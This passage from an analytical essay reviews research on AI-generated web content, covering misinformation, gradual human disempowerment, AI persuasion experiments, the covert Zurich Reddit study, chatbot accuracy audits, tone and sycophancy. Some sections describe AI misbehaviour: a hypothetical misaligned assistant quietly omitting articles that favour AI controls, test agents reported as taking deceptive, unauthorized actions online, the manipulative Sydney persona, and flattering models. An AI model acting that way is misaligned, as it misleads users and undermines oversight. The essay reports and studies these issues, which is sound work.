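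The AI share of web pages is roughly a quarter, which doesn't fit the literal claim that bots make most of the internet. Bots reportedly account for more than half of web traffic, but visiting a page doesn't add content to it.

### The argument that demand limits misinformation

In 2023, many commentators expected generative AI to cause a wave of misinformation. The best-known reply came from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), who called these fears overblown in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that more misinformation changes little unless people want more of it than they can already find. False stories were already cheap to make, free to read and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them. A small, very active group accounted for most of the consumption, and strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions were the most likely to seek them out.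 Since AI would not give people more hours in the day, most additional falsehoods would go unseen.

They gave similar replies to the fear of more convincing misinformation. They argued that propagandists already had Photoshop, and that most people got their news from a few mainstream outlets, which could use AI to improve their own work. Misleading content was so rare, they said, that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance in its favor. They also argued that the main cost of tailoring messages to each reader was reaching people, which generative AI did little to reduce.

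The three authors limited their claim. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies, and they set aside plausible errors that well-meaning users pass on by accident. They saw no clear way for such errors to become a serious risk to society, but the worry about them remains largely unanswered.

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay reaffirmed their scepticism in *Don't panic yet*. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That finding counts against the idea that people are gullible, but it partly supports the critics' point about distrust. If readers already doubt too much,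 a flood of fakes could reduce belief in true reports more than it increases belief in false ones.

Later work by others also suggests that many AI fakes have little effect. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that 43 claims had little or no potential for specific consequences, 24 because too few people believed them and 19 because acting on them would hardly have mattered. One of the 19 was an AI image of a supercar left intact by the Los Angeles fires. Experts still disagree about how much harm the rare serious case could do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one commented that the extra harm from misinformation "has a ceiling", while another feared that a single viral AI post about a trade deficit could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars.

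The demand argument is strongest where people choose their sources. It applies less well to feeds that play the next video automatically, where people can see a lot of material they never looked for. It also concerns falsehoods, while much of the critics' case is about harmless filler. Limited attention supports that case, because time spent watching an AI-generated cat video leaves less time for something a person made.

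## The concern about human disempowerment

People use the internet to influence one another, and they could lose that influence even if everything they read were accurate and pleasant. Neither case so far covers this loss, because both judge AI content by its quality or by its effect on the quality of human work. For example, a town's AI systems might write reliable summaries of every council meeting and answer complaints on the local forum politely and correctly. But if the councillors have stopped reading the forum because their own AI system condenses it into a weekly score of residents' mood, a well-informed resident can't persuade them by posting a good argument there.

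### Whose goals the AI serves

This worry has three versions. In the one that No77e named as the real danger, AI systems are misaligned and use their numbers and reach against human interests. They could do this without posting lies or abuse. For example, a misaligned assistant with the goal of avoiding tighter controls on AI could recommend accurate, friendly articles but leave out the ones that argue for such controls. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that test agents had taken unauthorized and deceptive actions on the live internet. But people would lose their influence over society only if many systems pushed in roughly the same direction for a long time and no one stopped them.

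In another version of the concern, AI systems do exactly what their owners want, but there are few owners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion and could buy the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A model might help both sides of a dispute about a bypass but refuse to help a campaign for a tax on AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could also have the opposite effect, by helping a small charity compete with richer rivals.

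The remaining version, gradual disempowerment, can happen without a misaligned system or a power-hungry owner. A newspaper replaces its columnists because a model is cheaper. Readers let an assistant choose their articles because it saves time, and a politician reads a model's digest of public opinion instead of letters. Each of them has a sensible reason, but together their choices leave ordinary people with less say over what their society thinks and does.

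### How culture could drift away from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in six premises and applies them to the economy, culture and the state. It starts from the claim that these systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. The paper defines culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and treats it as a kind of evolution in which recipes, songs and ideologies compete to spread. A recipe may spread because it feeds people well, while a chain letter may spread because it frightens them.

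Their second premise is that two things keep culture broadly good for people. One is deliberate effort, such as teaching, criticism and the moderation of forums. The other is that culture has always depended on people to create and spread it, which is easier to overlook because it has never been otherwise. A song has needed people to write it, like it and sing it to others. A sect that starves its members dies out, and communities with very destructive customs tend to lose out to their neighbours. This dependence has limited the harm that ideas can do but has not prevented it, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to genocide.

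They then argue that culture becomes less tied to people as AI takes over making, selecting and spreading it. The printing press changed how ideas spread and the video camera changed how people made films, but both still needed people. An AI model can write a story, recommend it to readers and summarise it for other AI systems. Content might then spread because it suits those systems.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that a story's success depends on its appeal to people, p, and its appeal to the AI systems that select content, m, and that AI does a share r of the selecting:

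success = (1 − r) × p + r × m

For example, a ghost story might score 8 with people and 4 with AI systems, while a list of facts scores 3 with people and 7 with AI systems. The ghost story wins 8 to 3 when people do all the selecting, but the list wins 5.8 to 5.2 when AI does 70% of it, even though people's tastes haven't changed. If AI systems had the same tastes as people, the share of selecting done by AI would make no difference.

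Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example of culture that suits machines. In early 2023, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make models from other companies adopt the same character. The harm was small, and much of the material spread because people found Sydney entertaining and shared it. Sydney is therefore a weak example of culture that no longer needs people, but it suggests that a pattern can last partly because models reproduce it easily.

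The fourth premise is that AI will follow existing bad incentives more effectively. Platforms already use automated tests and recommendation systems to make their feeds hard to leave, and AI could try far more variations, faster. People took years to become wary of spam email, and they might have much less time to become wary of these techniques.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. They use the same argument to answer the objection that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes for decades, so the links between the systems can spread harm as well as correct it. If people ask the state to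 protect them from AI content, the state gains power over what they see, perhaps just as it comes to depend less on their work and taxes.

Their final premise is that if all these systems drift this way, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and humanity could even die out. They also describe a milder outcome for culture, in which human art flourishes but matters less and less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before but remain marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this outcome obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be much less able to steer culture if it later took a harmful turn.

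### Objections to the argument

One objection is that people still choose what they watch. If AI videos became tedious or harmful, viewers could stop watching them, and ranking systems that learn from clicks would then rank them lower. Simon, Altay and Mercier rely on a similar idea when they argue that demand limits misinformation.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture also shapes what people want. Someone who grows up with an endlessly patient AI companion may find human friends tiresome and choose the AI instead. Opting out also gets harder as more conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems. But every generation gets its tastes from the culture around it, so this reply doesn't show that the new tastes would be worse. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture largely determines preferences and think researchers should examine how cultural patterns affect people's welfare.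 Welfare would be a better test than viewing figures, but using it makes the prediction harder to check.

A more hopeful objection is that aligned AI could strengthen people's choices. An assistant could skip videos its user regrets watching, or read a 400-page bill and tell her which clause affects her pension. In the example above, such an assistant would bring m closer to p. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

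They reply that aligning each system separately isn't enough. Every publisher could have a model that faithfully follows instructions to win clicks from other publishers, and readers would still get a worse selection of content. A delegate that protected its user's attention would help only if people could get one and publishers didn't find ways around it. This is a familiar problem of competition, and societies have sometimes solved such problems with regulation, so their argument doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable.

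A third objection is that this scenario assumes AI progress will continue without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this criticism of it and of a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden leap in capability, but it does require AI to keep getting better at work that people now do. The objection applies less to making cheap articles, which AI already does on a large scale, than to completely replacing people in choosing and passing on culture.

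The argument is clear on how people could lose influence, but there is little evidence on how far this has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is made by people. By that measure, Graphite's finding that people wrote most of the articles in Google Search is fairly reassuring, though it covers only one kind of content.

### How well AI persuades people

All three versions become more plausible if AI is good at changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a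 control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to it remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more than size. Building a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points.

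The team also trained a model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from an effect of about 6 points to 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Owning the largest models may therefore be less of an advantage than one would expect, although a company could still keep the best training methods to itself.

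The most persuasive conversations were full of checkable claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But the most persuasive models also became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system set up entirely for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% in the average condition.

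The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. This suggests that a more careful model could be about as persuasive while staying accurate. In these experiments, greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy, but people could still lose influence even if nearly everything online were true.

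An overlapping team then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three of the experiments, the conversations were about ten UK policy positions. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the positions and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best could win up to £1,000.

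| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The effects are measured relative to a chat about a neutral subject. The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other results pool all three.

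The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims they heard.

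In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026, the team again asked participants from the first three experiments about the same issues, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

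### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this limitation by secretly testing AI on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta".

In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), anonymous researchers report that their AI-powered accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. They randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. Some replies used only the text of the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's past posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote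 16 replies, used an AI judge to pick the best, and waited about 15 minutes before publishing it.

Personalised replies earned a delta in 18% of cases, replies based only on the post in 17%, and replies from the specially trained model in 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. Again, guessing personal details made little difference. During the experiment, no user voiced suspicion that AI had written the accounts' comments.

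The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomised posts between AI methods but didn't randomly assign any to human writers. The human figure includes anyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made, while the AI published the best of its 16 attempts. A comparison with experienced users who had earned many deltas is fairer, and the personalised AI still did better than 98% of them. But the researchers left out posts that somebody later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478. If people delete posts more often when a discussion goes badly, the remaining posts will make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%. This rate is lower partly because the accounts often commented more than once in a discussion.

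The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may therefore have come from invented experiences.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the subject was important enough to justify the experiment. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations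 of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the ethics board had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised replies without seeking new approval. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university said that its ethics committee had recommended changes but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the recommendations. The researchers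 eventually decided not to publish the results formally.

The critics have the stronger case on consent. People on the forum had agreed to hear opposing arguments, but not to take part in an experiment or to confide in someone with an invented trauma. The researchers could at least have consulted the moderators, who say they often help with studies when researchers approach them first.

### From one conversation to a whole society

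A large effect in one conversation can be small across a population. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have one chat like those in the 2026 experiments. An immediate effect of 12.9 points would shift average opinion among all voters by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points. Several months later, the shift would be about 0.1 points. If a rival campaign does the same, the two effects may largely cancel out.

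Persuading even 5% might be difficult. The policy chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that campaigns could easily get that much attention from people outside a paid study. They also note that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The effect on society also depends on what AI replaces. For example, a chat that replaces a misleading leaflet could leave a voter better informed.

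These limits may matter less for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. A company that changed how its chatbot discussed an issue could reach many of its users without running a campaign. The experiments don't show whether small effects fade between conversations or build up.

The experiments are also better evidence about deliberate persuasion than about gradual disempowerment. In each one, researchers told a model which opinion or action to promote and measured whether people moved towards it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about changes that nobody orders, such as changes in which stories children grow up with or whether people still expect a human reply when they write to a newspaper. These changes could take decades and might not alter anyone's answer to a question about UK policy.

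## Whether AI-written text is more accurate and kinder than human text

The hopeful view holds only if AI content is better than what people post themselves (A > H in the earlier notation). Researchers have started to compare AI and human text on accuracy and tone. The evidence on tone is fairly consistent, but the evidence on accuracy is much weaker than it first appears.

### Six beliefs about AI text

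In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six common beliefs about AI text on samples of real web pages. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of websites, for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with no more than one from any site. They dropped pages that weren't in English or whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words, and classified the rest with Pangram's commercial AI detector. By the first half of 2025, as much as 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

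For each belief, the team calculated one number per month, such as the share of pages with a positive tone, and checked whether it correlated with the AI share. The correlation coefficient, ρ, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there is really none. The team treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. They also surveyed 853 US adults. About 300 of them gave their opinion on each belief.

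| As AI text spreads... | Monthly measure | ρ | p | US adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the range of ideas shrinks | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| factual errors become more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 65% or 75% |
| writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
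| articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| text gets longer and emptier | How much a compression program shrinks the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

The survey figure for factual errors is uncertain because the paper's percentages for people who agreed, disagreed or were neutral add up to 110%. If only one of the three percentages is wrong, either 65% or 75% agreed. People who rarely used AI were more pessimistic than regular users. Among non-neutral answers, they agreed with the six beliefs 88% of the time, compared with 76% for regular users.

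Dolezal and colleagues found support only for the beliefs about ideas and cheerfulness. For these two, they also compared AI pages directly with the others. The average similarity score was a third higher between AI pages (0.070) than between non-AI pages (0.053), but both scores are close to zero, as one would expect for pages picked at random from the whole web. The difference in tone was much larger. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest.

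A basic weakness of the monthly correlations is that the AI share rose through most of the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose at the same time. If the Archive had started saving more small-business sites in 2024, for example, the samples would have become more cheerful even if people had written every page.

Comparing pages directly avoids that problem, but AI pages may also come from different kinds of site from human-written ones. Machine-written sites are more often commercial, as He and Govindan found, and sales copy is cheerful whether a person or a machine writes it. The tone classifier also used only the first 500 characters of each text, where businesses usually welcome their visitors.

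Some of the measures were too crude for a null result to mean much. Sequences such as "the" and "ing" turn up in almost any English text, so counting shared three-letter sequences is a poor way to tell whether writers are losing their own voices. The paper also defines its compression ratio in two opposite ways, though this hardly matters because the correlation is almost zero.

### Why the result on errors is weak

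The finding on factual errors matters most for the hopeful view. To measure accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, pick out up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page. Fifty paid annotators each searched for evidence on claims from five articles. They marked every claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. The error rate was the share of claims marked as refuted.

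The paper doesn't give the number of articles checked, but its design implies roughly 200 different articles. Fifty annotators checked five articles each, and about 20% of these 250 assignments overlapped so that the team could measure agreement. Over 33 months, that averages about six articles and at most 30 claims a month.

Thirty claims are far too few to measure a low error rate. The paper doesn't state an average rate in its text, so suppose that 5% of claims are false. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a monthly figure, is then:

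√(0.05 × 0.95 / 30) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points. In about a fifth of months, the annotators would find no false claims at all, and in others they might find three or four.

If AI pages had an error rate of 10%, twice the 5% rate of human pages, and made up 35% of all pages, the overall error rate would be 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 10% = 6.75%. The spread of AI text would then have added 1.75 points over the whole period, less than half of the random variation in a single month.

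If AI pages had twice the error rate of human pages and the AI share rose steadily from zero to 35%, the expected correlation would be only about 0.12. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The study therefore had roughly a one in ten chance of detecting such a difference. The actual chance was lower, because claims from the same page tend to be right or wrong together.

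Sorting the same claims, up to 1,000 of them, by whether the page was AI or human would have worked better. The team already had an AI score for each page, and this comparison would have had about an even chance of detecting a doubled error rate. But they compared AI and human pages only on similarity and tone.

The definition of an error also leaves out some likely falsehoods. If a model invents a satisfied customer for a plumber's website, nobody can refute the story, so the annotators would probably mark it as lacking evidence. GPT-4o mini might not even select it, since it was told to favour specific facts.

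The study would probably have detected the problem if half the claims on AI pages were false. But its sample is too small to show whether AI pages are somewhat more accurate than human ones or twice as inaccurate. Dolezal and colleagues read too much into it when they write that factual accuracy "may not be a concern in online discourse at present".

### Audits of AI answers

Other researchers have checked chatbots' answers to questions, but this only indirectly tests the content that people publish using chatbots.

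For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to an EBU press release (2025), 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study but still made many errors.

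According to Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, the journalists rated nearly 3,000 answers, and a Polish replication presented in January 2026 gave similar results. The journalists also judged whether answers separated opinion from fact and gave a non-expert enough context. Many human posts about the news would also fail these journalistic standards, but nobody tested such posts in the same way. The result supports caution about chatbots as a source of news, but it doesn't show whether they do better than the average person online.

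NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat specific falsehoods. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit repeated false claims about the news in 35% of cases. A year earlier, the chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the questions. By 2025 they could search the web and answered every question, but their searches also turned up propaganda.

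Claude repeated false claims in 10% of cases, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's model in 57%. The published rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each is probably based on about 30 questions and could be off by more than 10 points. Still, Gemini was among the best here but the worst in the EBU study. A chatbot can reject a false story and still cite its sources badly, so a single accuracy score would hide such differences.

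A newer test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They tested six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

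On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR also found that they left false stories completely unchallenged less often than traditional search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse, though they still challenged most of the falsehoods. Many people probably read these summaries without choosing to ask an AI system, so errors in them may matter more.

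This is the best evidence here that AI answers can be more accurate than ordinary search results. But the test covered only foreign propaganda, and some pages in search results are themselves AI-generated, so it doesn't strictly compare AI with human text. A chatbot that handles famous hoaxes well may do worse on a local planning dispute that no fact-checker has written about.

Chatbots have done less well in tests on everyday news. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important events in Quebec, with a link for each. They gave him 839 web addresses, of which only 311 led to an actual article. The article matched the chatbot's summary in 142 cases. When searchers found a missing toddler alive, Grok falsely claimed that her mother had abandoned her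 to go on holiday.

Other recent audits found problems that a count of debunked stories would miss. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right but fail on context and judgement, which can support conspiracy theories. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots pass on material from Russian state media under EU sanctions (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

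### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots might also improve the information environment by talking people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 99.2% of them true and none false.

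The model could respond to each person's own evidence, which a general fact-checking article can't do. The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that much of the persuasion comes from facts, but the effect of their policy conversations mostly wore off. Differences in subject and method could explain why the earlier effect lasted.

These results come from people who agreed to talk with a model instructed to correct them. Someone who is sure the moon landings were faked has little reason to start such a conversation. Public corrections, such as Grok's replies on X, can reach people who didn't ask for them, but a short reply in the middle of an argument is quite different from a patient private conversation.

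### Accurate models and false content

Even a very accurate model can produce false content, because users can ask for it. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow, ran a largely AI-powered network of fake news sites with names such as *The Houston Post* and *The Chicago Chronicle*, according to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*. When he published an invented story about corruption in Ukraine, the model may have been following his instructions rather than making a mistake.

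An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 5% of the claims in human-written articles are false. A model makes false claims only 3% of the time when its users want the truth, but one in 20 of its articles comes from an operator who orders propaganda in which 60% of the claims are false. The error rate across all its articles is then:

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 60% = 5.85%

The model makes honest mistakes less often than people do, but the content it produces is less accurate overall because slightly more than half of the false claims come from the 5% of articles that the propagandist ordered. A better model could eliminate the honest mistakes, but the propagandist's false claims would remain unless the model also refused the propagandist's requests.

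People also ask human writers for falsehoods, so the comparison depends on how much AI increases the supply of them. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since propagandists began using generative AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that more articles don't necessarily mean more readers. But the articles can still reach people through chatbots.

In the 2024 audit that Futurism describes, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 570 prompts about 19 false stories from Dougan's network. Some prompts asked for an article about a false story, while others only asked whether it was true or what had happened. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about a third of their responses, often citing Dougan's websites as sources.

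The Decoder gives a later example from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. The network had spread a story that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu compared his fellow citizens to a flock of sheep. Six of the ten chatbots in the August 2025 audit presented this as fact, including Claude, which had the lowest overall rate of repeating false claims. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

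An audit of a chatbot with web search partly measures the quality of the web. The same model could become less accurate next year if more people publish falsehoods for it to find. Choosing sources better could make it more accurate, so the trend may differ between companies.

### Why a positive tone isn't kindness

In the data from Dolezal and colleagues, AI pages are clearly more cheerful than human ones. Cheerful text isn't necessarily kind, so this doesn't by itself support No77e's prediction of a kinder internet.

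A sentiment classifier estimates the mood of a text from its wording. An advert that reads "I threw away my insulin and I've never felt better!" would probably score as positive, although it could kill someone who followed it. A message that reads "I'm so sorry about your dad, cancer is horrible" is kind but would probably score as negative. Kindness depends on how a text treats people and what it does for them, which the classifier doesn't measure.

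Cheerfulness can also be a fault. A tenants' forum needs people to say that the landlord ignored the mould, and a patient group needs to hear about side effects. Dolezal and colleagues worry that a web full of upbeat text could push such complaints and disagreements aside. They haven't shown this is happening, because they measured the tone of pages and not whether people had stopped complaining.

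Measures of hostility are closer to what No77e meant. Researchers usually run comments through a toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely people are to find a text rude or abusive. These classifiers can miss polite contempt and may flag friends who swear at each other affectionately. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* also uses a hostility score based on how close a comment's words are in meaning to the word "hate". That score could rate a comment condemning hatred as hostile.

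### Hostility in AI and human comments

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons of AI and human text. They had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships from the same starting point. Some agents had no particular identity, while others had personas based on the personality, demographics and writing habits of real Reddit users.

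The AI comments were more positive and substantially less toxic than the human ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found even less toxicity on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write all the posts and comments, so the pattern isn't limited to the model in their simulation. The gap supports the hopeful view, at least for agents that haven't been instructed to be unpleasant.

Their experiment with 221 students also bears on kindness. Over four days, the students took part in nine online discussions, some of which included AI agents. In the discussions without AI, 63% of participants got no reply, compared with 27% in those with ordinary AI agents and 21% in those with agents that had personas. Being ignored online is common and rather discouraging, and an agent can easily reply to a comment no one else has answered. These figures don't measure whether a reply from a machine makes people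 feel welcome.

Politics may be a harder case, since people often write about it to attack the other side. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that models soften the emotional tone of political discussion but make it more ideologically polarised. The softer tone fits the Reddit results. The polarisation seems to conflict with Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions, and suggests that politeness and moderate views don't always go together.

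AI agents can be hostile. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found toxic posts on Chirper, a social network whose users are language models. Most came from many moderately toxic accounts rather than a few extreme ones, and earlier studies of people found much the same. But toxic accounts on Chirper were less inclined to interact mainly with each other than those on a human network. On a measure where 0 means no such clustering, Chirper scored 0.064 and the human network scored 0.125.

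In one simulation, the AI users were more toxic overall than the people they imitated. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) recreated a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site that has since closed. The average toxicity score was 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on the real forum. The difference came from opening posts, which scored 0.116 in the simulation and 0.031 on Voat. The simulated comments were slightly less toxic than the real ones.

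The simulated users had personas that included a tendency towards toxicity, and the results were sensitive to how the researchers wrote those personas. This matches the pattern for accuracy, since a model writes politely by default but may write more nastily if a user asks it to. Reddit comments are also only one sample of human writing, and the comparison would look different against a strictly moderated knitting forum or the replies under a politician's post.

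### Flattery

A polite model can still treat its users badly by telling them what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants did this. The likely cause they found is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

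Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister after an argument about money. The chatbot could flatter him by praising him for setting boundaries, but it might be kinder to ask what she said and whether he has considered her side. The flattering answer would probably do better on measures of both sentiment and toxicity, and he might also rate it higher. Some of the harm from that answer would fall on his sister, who has no part in the conversation.

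Flattery may work differently on published pages, because the model's output is meant to please the person giving the instructions, not the reader. A restaurant owner who asks for a description of his restaurant will get "a warm, unforgettable dining experience" even if the food is mediocre. Dolezal and colleagues attribute the cheerful tone of AI pages to models' flattery and optimism. If they are right, much of that cheerfulness benefits the publisher and does little for the reader.

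### What AI does to reviews

Online reviews are a useful test because readers need them to be informative more than pleasant. "Great location, friendly staff and a lovely stay" could describe almost any hotel. "The lift was broken and our window faced a tram stop" is less pleasant but helps someone choose a room.

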